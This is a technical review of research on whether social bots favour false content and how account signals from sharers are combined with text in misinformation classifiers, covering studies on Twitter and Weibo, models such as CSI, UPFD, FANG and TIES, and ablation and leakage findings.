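The exposed networks posted falsehoods, opinions and true stories in proportions that are mostly unknown. To learn whether suspicious accounts favour falsehood, researchers therefore have to start from the content and look at who shared it. Two studies from 2018 have shaped the debate, and people often cite them for opposite conclusions.

Over ten months in 2016 and 2017, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues collected about 14 million tweets linking to 400,000 articles from websites that journalists and fact-checkers had rated as unreliable (*The Spread of Low-Credibility Content by Social Bots*, 2018). They ran Botometer on a sample of the accounts that had shared the articles. It classified 6% of the sampled accounts as bots, but those accounts had posted 31% of the tweets linking to the unreliable sites.

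Bots were especially common in the first seconds after a link to an article appeared on Twitter. They also tended to mention users with many followers, presumably to get those users to share it. Humans did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted bots about as readily as they retweeted other humans. The researchers suggested that a small number of bots could make an article look popular enough for people to start sharing it.

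There are two reasons for caution. The labels apply to whole websites, so a true article on an unreliable site counts as low-credibility. Botometer also tends to give hyperactive humans high bot scores, and if some of the 6% were such people, their tweets inflated the bots' 31%.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, compared how true and false stories spread through about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017. About 3 million people had shared the stories, each of which had been judged by at least one of six fact-checking organisations. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The researchers had used a bot detector to remove bots before this analysis, and the main results did not change when they put the bots back. Bots had accelerated true and false stories at about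 the same rate, and the researchers concluded that humans were responsible for the wider spread of falsehood.

Undetected bots would have stayed in the "human" data, so the study can't show that bots had no effect. Its stories were also unusual because fact-checkers choose claims that are already attracting attention, so a bot network that pushes stories nobody else notices would hardly appear in the data.

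The two findings are compatible, because bots can post a large share of the links to unreliable sites and still spread true stories just as much as false ones. Bot activity helps a classifier only if those two rates differ, and only Vosoughi and colleagues compared them for the same kind of material. They found almost no difference, so the presence of bots would be nearly useless in a classifier as a sign of falsehood.

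### Bots on Weibo

In *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) make a similar comparison on Weibo, a Chinese platform that resembles X. They collected 11,393 posts that Weibo's moderators had judged false between April 2018 and April 2024, and 16,416 real items, about half from verified news media and half from the platform's trending topics. The two sets mentioned similar people and places, so that a classifier could not separate them by subject alone.

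To identify bots, they hired annotators to judge 48,536 active accounts, with three people judging each one, and kept only annotators who had correctly classified more than 80% of a set of test accounts. They then trained several models on the annotated accounts' posts and profiles and averaged the models' results. This labelled 68,040 of the accounts connected to the news items as bots and 411,635 as human.

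| Share of bots among accounts with a label | Around false items | Around real items |
|---|---|---|
| All who liked, reposted or commented | 13.4% | 16.8% |
| Those who reposted, average per item | 29.3% | 31.1% |
| Those who commented, average per item | 10.9% | 14.7% |

Bots were slightly rarer around false items than around real ones on all three measures. Wan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that bots play a central role in spreading misinformation, partly because bots made up 20.2% of the active accounts that originally published the false posts. They don't give the same figure for real items, and it would be a poor comparison anyway because verified news media published half of those items.

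The study also found that bots' comments on false items resembled one another more than humans' comments did, and that most took a clear position. Among users who had engaged with two or more false items on the same topic, the share of bots reached 50% on many topics but was zero on about half of them. With 11,393 items spread over 2,270 topics, many of these groups must have been small, so a few accounts could produce either result.

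The comparison between false and real items has weaknesses too. The researchers could label only about 40% of the participants, because the rest had posted too little, and they acknowledge that their models miss some bots. People who discuss a false item are also not necessarily spreading it. Only about 1% of comments openly supported the item under discussion, and false items drew more comments that rejected their claims. Reposting is a better measure of spread, and on average about seven in ten of the labelled accounts that reposted a false item were human.

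### Cancer claims on Twitter

Karami and colleagues took 81 false claims about cancer from fact-checking sites, such as the claim that marijuana cures it, and found 268,280 matching English-language tweets from the United States between 2011 and 2021. They labelled 2,000 of these by hand and used them to train a classifier, which had an accuracy of 80% and marked about two-thirds of the tweets as endorsing a false claim. The endorsing tweets came from 96,836 accounts.

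Botometer could score only 66.9% of those accounts, mostly because the others had been suspended or deleted. Published cut-offs for labelling an account a bot vary, so the researchers averaged the results for every cut-off from 2.5 to 4, in steps of 0.1, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, bots made up 48.5% of the accounts and produced 59.1% of the activity.

This is by far the highest share of bots in any of these studies, and the least well supported. Averaging over sixteen cut-offs does not make any of them correct, and the researchers don't report checking a sample of accounts by hand. They also cite earlier studies of health misinformation in which the share of bots ranged from 0.86% to 45%. Much of that range probably reflects differences in method. The study has no matching set of true claims about cancer, so it can't show that bots preferred the false ones. Bots that advertise health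 products might have been just as common around accurate posts.

Karami and colleagues compared activity before and after Twitter introduced three measures: removing accounts in 2017, reducing the visibility of suspicious ones in 2018, and labelling misleading content in 2020. They estimate that the removals cut bots' activity by 98% and the visibility limits cut it by 86%, while the labels had no significant effect. None of the measures significantly changed how many humans shared the claims or how much those humans posted.

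If those estimates are even roughly right, the 59.1% is misleading for recent years. Most of the bot activity must have happened before 2017, and humans must have posted nearly all the cancer misinformation in the last years of the data. However, Twitter's measures coincided with other changes on the platform, and the study had no comparison group of unaffected accounts.

### The accounts that spread the most

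In *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2025) tried to predict which accounts would spread the most links to low-credibility websites in the near future. They treated humans and bots alike and did not use a bot detector. They counted a website as low-credibility if NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites from 0 to 100, scored it 39 or below.

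Their main dataset contains 371,586 retweets by 51,962 users from the Italian debate about COVID-19 vaccines between December 2020 and October 2021. They ranked accounts using the first 80% of the retweets. To test the rankings on the last 20%, they removed the highest-ranked accounts one by one and counted how many retweets of low-credibility links disappeared with them.

| Accounts removed | Low-credibility retweets that disappeared |
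|---|---|
| 3 | 34.0% |
| 10 | 45.8% |
| 100 | 62.3% |
| 1,000 | 81.8% |

The ranking in the table comes from a random forest with six features. Two measure how much and how early an account retweets low-credibility posts. Two measure how closely its retweets match those of other accounts, as in a similarity network. The last two measure how often other people retweet the account's own low-credibility posts.

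One of these last two, the TASH-Index, did almost as well by itself. It is based on the h-index, which academics use to rate researchers. An account has an h-index of 5 if other users retweeted five of its low-credibility posts at least five times each, but not six posts at least six times each. The TASH-Index calculates an account's h-index for each fortnight and averages it with the account's previous TASH-Index, so recent activity counts for more. An account with an h-index of 8, 4 and 2 in successive fortnights would have a TASH-Index of 8, then 6, then 4. Removing the ten accounts with the highest TASH-Index also eliminated 45.8% of the retweets.

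The random forest's advantage disappears for larger numbers of accounts. At 100 accounts, counting the retweets each account's low-credibility posts had received did better, with 66.9%.

Coordination contributed little to identifying the ten worst spreaders, who stood out because many other people retweeted them. It was more useful for accounts ranked roughly 10th to 1,000th, which mainly retweeted others. Retweeting early was a worse indicator than retweeting often, which is surprising given the early-acting bots that Shao and colleagues described.

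The percentages are upper limits on what a platform could achieve, because the calculation assumes that nobody takes the removed accounts' place or finds the same links elsewhere. The method identifies accounts by their record of sharing unreliable links, so it can't rank new accounts or show whether an account is suspicious in any other way.

The study does not identify the top accounts. An earlier Twitter study by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), which introduced the h-index for this purpose, examined such accounts by hand. Many belonged to political commentators, influencers, or low-credibility media outlets and people connected with them. The owners of such accounts want to be recognised, so a detector that looks for hidden identities or automated posting would be unlikely to flag them.

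Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter*, matched more than 600,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records, so they knew that the account holders were real people. During the 2020 election, 2,107 of them, about 0.3%, shared 80% of the group's fake news. These people were more likely than the rest to be older, female and Republican. Their posting didn't look automated, and they seem to have persistently retweeted by hand. Because the study began with registered voters, it excluded covert networks and doesn't measure how much fake news they spread.

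### How strong the link is

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that posts shared by bots are more likely to be false. The two studies that compared true and false items found either no difference or slightly more bots around the true ones. The studies that found many bots around unreliable content either had no true content to compare it with or, like the study by Shao and colleagues, compared it with articles by fact-checkers, which are an unusual kind of true content.

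In the Weibo data, bots made up 13.4% of the accounts discussing false posts and 16.8% of those discussing true ones. If 11% of posts are false, as Science Feedback found on X, learning that a randomly chosen account in a post's discussion is a bot should lower a classifier's estimate that the post is false from 11% to about 9%. If bots were three times as common around false posts as around true ones, the estimate would rise to 27%. Detector error could account for the small difference in the Weibo data, but nothing in those figures suggests a factor of three.

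Coordination has a slightly better record than automation, because methods for detecting it have found real operations such as fox8. But here too the evidence concerns particular campaigns. The coordinated accounts in the Israel–Hamas data mostly shared posts that were not misleading, and nobody has published a comparison of coordinated and ordinary accounts large enough to give a general rate of falsehood.

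How much bots contribute also depends on the kind of falsehood. Humans spread most of the rumours that appeal to them, such as the false stories that fact-checkers examined on Twitter and the false posts on Weibo. The same is probably true of cancer claims since Twitter began removing accounts in 2017, and of partisan fake news, which a small group of highly active people share by hand. In vaccine debates, a few widely followed accounts produce much of the material and large numbers of others pass it on. Bots matter more when an operator wants volume and expects little unprompted sharing, as in cryptocurrency promotion and many state campaigns, and much of what the bots post gets no response.

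Some operations, such as the Russian research centre's, fall between these extremes. A covert organisation forges a document and relies on genuine users to spread it. Account signals can help in such cases only if they include the first accounts that posted the claim, before people who believed it made up most of those sharing it.

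## How account signals are combined with text

A post has one text, but thousands of accounts may share it. A classifier that uses both has to summarize the accounts as a fixed set of numbers and combine these with numbers from the text. The simplest designs average the account data across everyone who shared the post. More complex ones also use the order in which accounts shared it, or who passed it to whom.

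### Averages over the sharers

Suppose 50 accounts have shared a post. A program looks up each account, runs a bot detector on it, and computes the share of accounts flagged as bots and the median account age. It then appends these two numbers to the post's text features, and a single model learns a weight for each feature.

In an invented logistic model, the constant is −0.5 and the text features contribute +0.2. The total of −0.3 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.3) = 0.43 that the post is false, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the model does not flag it. The table adds the accounts, 20 of which the bot detector has flagged.

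| Input | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −0.5 |
| Text features | | | +0.2 |
| Share of sharers flagged as bots | 0.4 | 2.5 | +1.0 |
| Median account age in years | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | +0.4 |

The probability rises to 0.60 and the model flags the post. (In practice, training with the new features would also change the constant and the text weights.)

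Now suppose the post is true. A woman films an explosion from her balcony and uploads the video with an excited caption, which also contributes +0.2. Thirty people share it, and so do 20 bots that repost anything with a trending hashtag. The inputs are the same as in the table, so the model flags her post too. Without the bots, and with the same median age, the probability would have been 0.35. Ten bots would have been enough to push it just over the threshold. A more flexible model would make the same mistake unless it had other information, because the two posts have identical inputs.

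In *Hierarchical Propagation Networks for Fake News Detection*, Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2019) computed 32 summary features for each story in the FakeNewsNet collection. Some describe tweets and retweets, such as the share of bots among the accounts and the time from the first tweet to the last. Others describe replies, such as how long the conversation lasted and how positive it was. The researchers then joined these features to measurements of the article's word choice or rhetorical structure.

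Their figures give little reason for a bot weight as large as 2.5. On average, bots made up 23% of the accounts that spread a false PolitiFact story and 21% of those that spread a true one, and the difference was not significant. In the invented model, a gap of two percentage points would add 0.05 to the total and raise a probability of 0.43 to 0.44. For GossipCop's celebrity stories, the shares were 29% for false stories and 32% for true ones, so the weight should be negative.

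*The Role of User Profiles for Fake News Detection* (Shu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) also used FakeNewsNet, but pooled accounts across stories, comparing all those that had shared at least one false story with all those that had shared a true one. On GossipCop, Botometer scored 21% of the false-story sharers and 19% of the true-story sharers above 0.5, which reversed the direction of the difference. On PolitiFact, the figures were 14.2% and 13.7%. Pooling may explain part of the reversal, since a story with 5,000 sharers counts for much more than a story with five. A developer's choice of average can therefore determine whether bots count for or against a post.

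### CSI and the order of events

The average age of 50 accounts that share a post is the same whether they share it within a minute or over a month. Developers can add timing features by hand, but they have to guess which ones matter. A recurrent neural network processes events one at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one, so the final state depends on the whole sequence, including the order.

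Ruchansky, Seo and Liu (2017), in *CSI*, built a system of this kind with three parts, called Capture, Score and Integrate.

Capture processes what users posted about an article, hour by hour, and skips the empty hours. Its input for each hour is

x = (η, Δt, x_u, x_τ)

where η is the number of posts, Δt is the time since the last hour with any posts, x_u describes the users who posted, and x_τ describes the text of their posts. On Twitter data this came to 122 numbers per hour. The final state of the network, after one more layer, is a list v that summarises the response to the article. The text in this design is what users wrote about the article, not the article itself.

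Score rates the users. It starts from a table that records, for every pair of users, how many articles both engaged with. A standard compression method (singular value decomposition) reduces each user's row to 50 numbers, yᵢ. The network then computes

ỹᵢ = tanh(W yᵢ + b)

sᵢ = σ(w · ỹᵢ + c)

where tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, σ is the logistic function from the example above, and W, w, b and c come from training. The result sᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for user i.

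The Integrate module averages the scores of the users who engaged with the article. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 average 0.6. It appends this average to the list v and uses a logistic formula to turn the longer list into the probability that the article is false.

The three parts train together using labels for articles but none for users. A high user score therefore means that users with similar sharing habits tend to appear around false articles, not that the user resembles a bot. The scores correlated moderately (0.53 on Twitter and 0.49 on Weibo) with the fraction of a user's activity that concerned false articles. This is weak support for the scores, because that fraction is calculated partly from the labels used to train the system.

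Most users also had little history to score. The Twitter data averaged 2.5 posts per user (592,391 posts by 233,719 users), and the Weibo data averaged 1.3. If a user appears with only one article, the table records only who else engaged with that article. Ruchansky and colleagues had plenty of time to observe each article, since the records covered an average of 83 days on Twitter and 75 on Weibo.

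### Graph neural networks on the sharer graph

CSI's sequence doesn't record who passed an article to whom. A sharer graph links each post to the accounts that shared it, and many versions also link accounts that follow or have reposted from one another. Graph neural networks can process this graph the way they process follower networks in bot detection, except that the final layer classifies the post instead of the account.

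A widely used version, GraphSAGE, comes from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017). In its simplest form, each round replaces the list of numbers hᵥ of every node v (a post or an account) with

new hᵥ = f(W₁ hᵥ + W₂ · mean(hᵤ)), over the neighbours u of v

W₁ and W₂ are the weights for the node's own numbers and for its neighbours' average, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. GraphSAGE averages over a fixed-size random sample of neighbours, so updating a post with a million sharers takes no more computation than updating one with a hundred. Because the network learns only the weights during training, it can also process posts and accounts that were not in the training data.

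Suppose accounts A and B repost a post directly, and C and D repost it from A. Each node has one number, which is higher if the post's text or the account's profile resembles those seen with known false posts. A node's own number has a weight of 1, and its neighbours' average has a weight of 0.5. One round gives the following.

| Node | Starting value | Neighbours | Neighbours' average | New value |
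|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | 0.2 | A, B | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.6 | Post, C, D | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.4 | Post | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.9 | A | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| D | 0.7 | A | 0.6 | 1.00 |

After this round, the post's value reflects A and B but not C and D, which are two links away. C and D affect it in the second round, through A, when the same weights would raise it to 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80. The network then averages the values of all the nodes into one summary of the graph (0.81 after the first round) and passes it to a final classifier. If C and D had reposted directly from the post, its value after one round would have been 0.53 instead of 0.45. The result depends on how the post spread as well as on who spread it, so attackers can manipulate it by changing the pattern of reposts.

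The shape of a retweet graph is partly a guess. Twitter's data listed the original tweet as the source of every retweet, even when a user had found it through someone else's retweet. Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, assumed that a user had retweeted from the most recent earlier sharer they followed. If they followed none, the assumed source was the earlier sharer with the most followers. Saikia, Gundale and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling Social Context for Fake News Detection*, used mentions and timing instead, because Twitter's limits on data requests would have made it hard to get follower lists for new posts. The two methods can produce different graphs for the same post.

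Each node in Monti and colleagues' network represents a tweet and its author, using numbers that describe the author's profile and activity, the tweet's text, and its replies and retweets. The network learns how much weight to give each neighbour instead of taking a plain average, and it can distinguish "follows" links from "passed the story to" links.

### UPFD and what sharers posted before

A user's earlier posts may say more about them than their profile does. Dou, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection*, started from the psychological finding that people prefer information that confirms their beliefs. If a false story claims that a vaccine causes infertility, many of its sharers will probably have posted against vaccines before. Their system, UPFD, works as follows:

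1. Collect the 200 most recent tweets of every account that retweeted the story.
2. Turn each tweet into a list of numbers with a language model, and average the lists to describe the account. Turn the story's text into numbers with the same model.
3. Build a graph with the story at the root and the accounts as the other nodes.
4. Run a graph neural network and average all the nodes into one list.
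5. Join this list to the story's text numbers again, and classify the result with a small neural network.

The text enters twice because the averaging in step 4 dilutes it. With 100 sharers, the story is only one node in 101.

The PolitiFact stories had about 130 sharers on average, so UPFD needs around 26,000 old tweets to classify one. Some accounts no longer existed when Dou and colleagues collected the tweets. Removing these accounts would have broken the chains of retweets, so the researchers kept them in the graph and gave them random tweets from other sharers of the same story. This makes a suspended bot look like a typical sharer, so the system has little chance to learn from the accounts that Twitter had found most suspicious. *Nothing Stands Alone* (2022) reuses the UPFD data because many of the original accounts had become inaccessible.

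### FANG and the wider network

UPFD builds a separate graph for each story. Nguyen, Sugiyama and colleagues (2022), in *FANG*, put 1,054 articles, the 442 websites that published them and 54,461 Twitter users into a single graph. It has four kinds of link:

- A user follows another user.
- A website's homepage links to another website.
- A website published an article.
- A user took a position on an article.

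Each node starts with numbers computed from the text of an article's body, a website's homepage and "About us" page, or a user's profile description. There is no bot score.

The last kind of link addresses a weakness in the averages above, which count every sharer alike. Many people engage with a false story to reject it, so FANG sorts users' posts by the position they take. A post that matches the article's headline once links, emojis and punctuation are removed counts as a repeat of the headline. A language model trained on labelled examples sorts the remaining posts into support and denial, and a second model splits the supporting posts into neutral and negative ones. The model that separates support from denial was right on 89% of test examples, and its errors carry over into FANG. Bot scores couldn't do this sorting, because *Angry but Accurate* (2026) found that they barely differed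 between accounts whose tweets support misinformation and accounts whose tweets oppose it.

FANG uses GraphSAGE to compute a vector for each user and website. A recurrent network then processes each article's engagements forward and backward in time, using the user's vector, their stance and the time since publication. FANG weights the engagements by their relevance to the article and combines the result with the article's own vector. It then appends the website's vector and computes a probability with a logistic layer.

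FANG is trained simultaneously to match the true/false labels, to give similar numbers to closely connected users or websites, and to predict which position each user took. The last two goals don't require fact-checkers' labels, so the system can learn from the whole graph even when few articles have been checked.

Once trained, FANG placed 68% of its weight for false articles on engagements in the first 12 hours, compared with 48% for true ones, so early accounts matter most when an article is false. FANG computes a new article's numbers from its neighbours in the graph, without retraining or reprocessing the whole graph. CSI's table of user pairs has no such shortcut and takes a lot of computation when there are many users.

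### Early and late fusion

Developers must also choose when to combine text and account features. In early fusion, they join all the features and train one classifier on them. In late fusion, one classifier scores the text, another scores the accounts, and a third step combines the two scores. The logistic example above is early fusion. CSI and UPFD fall in between because separate networks process the inputs but are trained together.

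In *Multimodal Misinformation Detection Using Early Fusion of Linguistic, Visual, and Social Features*, Shahi (2025) tested early fusion on 1,529 tweets about elections and COVID-19 that contained both text and an image. The account features included a Botometer score from 0 to 5, the account's age, its follower counts and the owner's gender, guessed from their name. Shahi rescaled these numbers, converted the text and image into lists of numbers, and fed everything into one layer before classification. The best version reached an F1 score of only 0.59, and Shahi reports that the bot score was not promising.

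Account age would have been hard to use in this data too. The accounts behind false tweets averaged 3,801 days old and the others 3,914, a difference of 3%. Shahi also measured each account's age on 30 September 2022 instead of on the day of the tweet. An account that posted a false claim on its first day in April 2020 would have counted as two and a half years old, so the feature could not pick out accounts opened just to post such a claim. The features also included like and retweet counts, which a new tweet does not yet have.

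Late fusion can be as simple as a weighted average:

p = α · p_text + (1 − α) · p_accounts

If the text score is 0.43, the account score is 0.80 and α is 0.6, the combined score is 0.58. Developers usually choose α by trying several values on held-out examples. *BERTopic-Virality Prioritisation* (2026) chose 0.6 this way, although its second score came from a verification step, not from accounts. Any system that rates accounts could supply the account score. *SMSD* (2026), for instance, combines profiles, gaps between posts, network position and conversations to identify users who spread falsehoods.

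If the model is more flexible than plain logistic regression, early fusion can learn how signals interact, for example that a new account matters more when the text makes a medical claim. Late fusion can't learn this because it combines only a text score and an account score. But developers can train the text and account models on different data and replace one without retraining the other. If the account score is missing, the text score can still be used alone.

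Facebook's researchers chose late fusion. Noorshams, Verma and Hofleitner (2020), in *TIES*, describe a system that the company built to find misinformation, fake accounts and advertisers who don't pay. For a post, its input is a sequence of up to 512 reactions, comments and shares. Each event is a list of numbers that describes:

- the type of action, such as "like", "anger" or "share"
- the account that took it
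- the post itself
- the time since the previous event, where useful

Each account's numbers come from a separate model of Facebook's network, which has billions of nodes, and accounts with similar friends and groups get similar numbers. A recurrent network or one of two alternatives turns the sequence into a score. Another model scores the post's text and images. A logistic regression combines only these two scores into the final estimate.

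The researchers trained this last step on posts that neither model had trained on, so that neither score would look too reliable and get too much weight. The interaction score did worse than the content score, but the two combined did better than either alone.

Noorshams and colleagues call the system "production ready" and say it can run on up to 200 machines in parallel, but the published results come from stored posts. About 10% of the 130,000 posts were misinformation, and the sample did not reflect the true mix on Facebook. The paper does not report the system's precision in live use, which would therefore differ.

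### What each design needs at prediction time

| Design | Data on each account | Data on the post's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Averages with a bot score | Profile, and recent posts for a full Botometer score | Enough sharers for a stable average |
| CSI | Other articles the user has engaged with | Time and text of each post about the article |
| Graph network from Monti and colleagues | Profile, activity, whom the user follows | About two hours of tweets and retweets |
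| UPFD | 200 recent tweets, whom the user follows | Order of the retweets |
| FANG | Profile description, whom the user follows | Time and position of each engagement |
| Early fusion from Shahi | Profile and Botometer score | Like and retweet counts |
| TIES | Position in Facebook's network | Up to 512 reactions, comments and shares |

All of these designs are weakest just after a story is published. With five sharers, one flagged account makes the flagged share 0.2, which raises the probability in the invented model from 0.35 to 0.48. Monti and colleagues found that their network needed about two hours of spread to reach an AUC above 0.9 when it could use every tweet that linked to a story. To classify a story from one tweet and its retweets, they needed a chain of at least six tweets. Only 5,976 of their 158,951 chains (under 4%) were that long.

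*Ahead of the Spread* (2026) proposes simulating a post's spread with software agents to avoid waiting for it to spread among real users. But simulated sharers can't show whether real bots are pushing the post, so they give a classifier no new evidence about accounts.

New accounts are a problem even for posts that spread widely. CSI has no record of these accounts engaging with other articles, UPFD has few or no old tweets from them, and a Botometer score based on one or two tweets is unreliable. An operator who opens new accounts for each campaign would leave these systems with little more than the text and the timing.

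The platforms hold all the data in the table, which outsiders mostly lack. Botometer stopped scoring accounts live in 2023, so a university team would need a substitute to run Shahi's design on today's posts. Follower lists were already hard to collect at scale in 2022, when Saikia and colleagues left them out.

Training on old posts creates a further mismatch, because some of the accounts have since disappeared. When Karami and colleagues looked up accounts that had endorsed false cancer claims, Twitter had suspended 14.2% of them, 13.3% no longer existed, 4.5% had made their tweets private and 1.1% had no tweets left. A live classifier would have data on most of the suspended and deleted accounts, because they are still active when they share a post. A classifier trained years later learns mainly from the accounts that remain, which are less likely to be the bots it is meant to detect.

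## How much account signals add to text

In an ablation, researchers train a classifier with and without account signals and compare its accuracy on the same test items to measure what the signals add. The result depends on what they remove, because a graph neural network uses both data about each sharer, such as past posts, and records of who passed the story to whom.

### The connections

Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, tested whether the connections in sharer graphs improve detection. They used the FakeNewsNet stories and sharer graphs that Dou and colleagues had prepared for UPFD, which cover 5,464 celebrity stories from GossipCop and 314 political stories from PolitiFact. They compared five graph neural networks with a plain neural network that ignores the connections but still uses account data, because it averages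 the numbers for the story and its sharers. The table gives average accuracy over ten rounds of training and testing, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Uses connections | GossipCop | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No | 90.8% ± 3.0 | 74.3% ± 7.4 |
| GCN | Yes | 91.2% ± 1.7 | 70.5% ± 10.7 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 91.7% ± 1.8 | 76.3% ± 8.6 |
| GNNCL | Yes | 91.2% ± 6.3 | 80.7% ± 7.8 |
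| GAT | Yes | 91.5% ± 3.9 | 82.1% ± 4.3 |
| GCNFN | Yes | 96.1% ± 1.6 | 82.7% ± 5.5 |

On GossipCop, four of the five graph models beat the plain network by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error. GCNFN, a version of Monti and colleagues' network, led by 5.3 points, and its interval does not overlap the plain network's. The connections may not explain that lead, because GCNFN also passes the story's text features directly to its final layers, while the plain network averages them with those of about 57 other nodes.

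The PolitiFact results are too uncertain to rank the models. Each test round had about 31 stories, so a single story changed the accuracy by about three percentage points. GCN did worse than the plain network in these results.

Karn and Jensen then scrambled one kind of information at a time. When they rewired the connections at random and left the numbers in place, accuracy stayed above 90% on GossipCop and well above 70% for most models on PolitiFact. When they kept the connections and shuffled the numbers among all the nodes in the dataset, GAT and GraphSAGE fell to chance accuracy on GossipCop, while GCN and GNNCL still reached about 80%.

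Those two models must have been using something about the graphs themselves. Karn and Jensen suggest size or density, which correlated with the label. GCN can pick up size because it divides each neighbour's value by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts, then adds the results. If every account has the value 1 and reposted directly from the story, a story with 9 sharers gets 9 ÷ 3 = 3, and a story with 100 sharers gets 100 ÷ 10 = 10. GraphSAGE takes a plain average, which is 1 in both cases. Size is a poor clue for a live system, which may have to classify a story when only five of its eventual 500 sharers have reposted it.

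The connections in the graphs probably mattered little because most of the graphs are close to a star, with over 75% of the nodes one step from the news item and hardly any chains of reposts. Some of this shape may come from researchers' guesses about who retweeted from whom, and the real paths between users might be more useful.

Graph models can use connections between nodes when those connections are informative. Karn and Jensen also built artificial graphs in which one class was densely linked and the other was star-shaped. When the node features were pure noise, the plain network did no better than guessing, while the graph models did much better.

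Xu (2025), in *Enhancing Fake-News Detection with Node-Level Topological Features*, added two measures of connections to each account's data. Degree centrality is the account's number of links divided by the maximum possible. The local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs among its neighbours that are linked to each other. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false stories, rose from 0.77 to 0.85 (0.83 in the abstract) on the same PolitiFact stories and fell slightly on GossipCop.

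Xu also changed the type of graph network and the way it combines the nodes, so the two numbers may not have caused the gain. The clustering coefficient probably contributed nothing. Karn and Jensen count 314,262 nodes and 308,798 links in the 5,464 GossipCop graphs, an average of exactly one fewer link than nodes per graph. If every sharer is connected to its story, each graph must be a tree, which has no triangles, so the coefficient is zero for every account. Xu nonetheless reports higher clustering around false GossipCop stories, which is impossible if the graphs are trees.

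Degree centrality could have helped by revealing the size of the graph. An account from which nobody else reposted has one link, so its degree centrality in a graph of N nodes is 1/(N − 1), which is 0.1 for 11 nodes and 0.01 for 101. Xu found that false PolitiFact stories tended to have larger graphs than true ones.

### Profiles and timing

Data about the sharers may help even if the connections add little. To test this, Shu and colleagues (2019) averaged the profiles of each story's sharers and compared them with counts of word categories in the article. The profiles included fields such as registration date and follower count, as well as traits that software had inferred, such as age and political leaning.

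| Input | Accuracy on PolitiFact | Accuracy on GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Word categories in the article | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Sharers' profiles | 90.9% | 96.6% |
| Both | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Adding profiles to text raised accuracy by 9 points on PolitiFact and 21 on GossipCop. Shu and colleagues had first filtered out accounts that Botometer scored above 0.5, so the gain came mostly from differences between the remaining accounts rather than from bot detection. The profile fields alone, without the inferred traits, reached 87.0% and 89.4% accuracy.

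Registration time ranked as the most important profile feature, ahead of verification and political leaning. The importance scores themselves are unusable because the five that the paper lists add up to more than 1, which should be the total for all features. The paper attributes the ranking to people opening new accounts to spread fake news, but it also reports that sharers of false news had registered earlier than sharers of true news, by about 132 days on PolitiFact and 49 days on GossipCop. The forest was therefore probably not using registration time to link new accounts to false news.

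The comparison also favored the profiles because word categories represent an article crudely. Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero (2025), in *What Signals Really Matter for Misinformation Tasks?*, turned text into numbers with RoBERTa, a language model. On EVONS, a collection of 92,969 news articles, a small network that used only each article's title and description was 99.1% accurate. EVONS records total engagement on Facebook but nothing about individual accounts, so it can't be used to test what profiles would add, and they could add almost nothing to accuracy that high.

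FakeNewsNet includes account data, and the researchers were able to obtain its PolitiFact half. They represented each story as a sequence of tweets, each with its text and five numbers: the time since the first tweet, the author's follower and following counts, whether the author was verified, and the tweet's likes. Their best model on these sequences had an F1 score of 0.906. Logistic regression on the text alone had an F1 score of 0.899 and a slightly higher AUC (0.971 against 0.965).

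Savatteri and colleagues conclude that text is the primary signal and that the five account and timing numbers complement it. They give full ablation figures only for a different task, predicting which stories would get more likes than the median. On that task, the AUC was 0.807 with text alone, 0.724 with the five numbers alone and 0.823 with both. Adding the numbers to text thus raised the AUC by less than 0.02, even though one of them was likes, which determine the correct answer.

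### Memorising publishers and accounts

Leakage can distort these comparisons. It occurs when the test data share clues with the training data that would not help a live system. A classifier can then score well by memorizing which publishers or accounts publish or share false stories, without learning anything that applies to new ones.

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, measured the effect of having the same publishers in both the training and test data. They used NELA, a collection that labels articles by the rating of the site that published them. An accurate *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen is labelled unreliable because the site has a low rating. A classifier that recognises the site can therefore match the label whatever the article reports.

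RoBERTa was 97% accurate when the articles were split at random. When no publisher appeared in both training and test data, its accuracy averaged 80% and varied widely with the choice of publishers. The accuracy of a simple word-count model that used only titles fell less, from 77% to 67%. The 99.1% score on EVONS may also be inflated by publisher overlap, because Savatteri and colleagues do not mention separating publishers.

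Account identity can leak labels in a similar way. In *Revisiting Fake News Detection*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that most FakeNewsNet users with at least three shares had shared almost only true stories or almost only false ones. If all four stories an account shares in the training data are false, a model that recognises the account can guess that the next story it shares is false too.

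Some systems build this clue into the graph by linking stories that have sharers in common. The strength of the link between stories i and j is

Aᵢⱼ = Σᵤ Eᵤᵢ Eᵤⱼ

where Eᵤᵢ is the number of times user u shared story i. If three users each shared both stories once, the link has a strength of 3. The model can then carry over what it learned about a labelled story to an unlabelled one with the same audience.

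Using an account's record is legitimate if the record existed when the new story appeared. A random train-test split breaks this rule, because a model tested on a story from March may have trained on what the same accounts shared in June. Kim and colleagues retested four published systems, including FANG, UPFD and the network by Monti and colleagues, training them only on data from before a cut-off date. F1 scores fell by up to 8.6 points.

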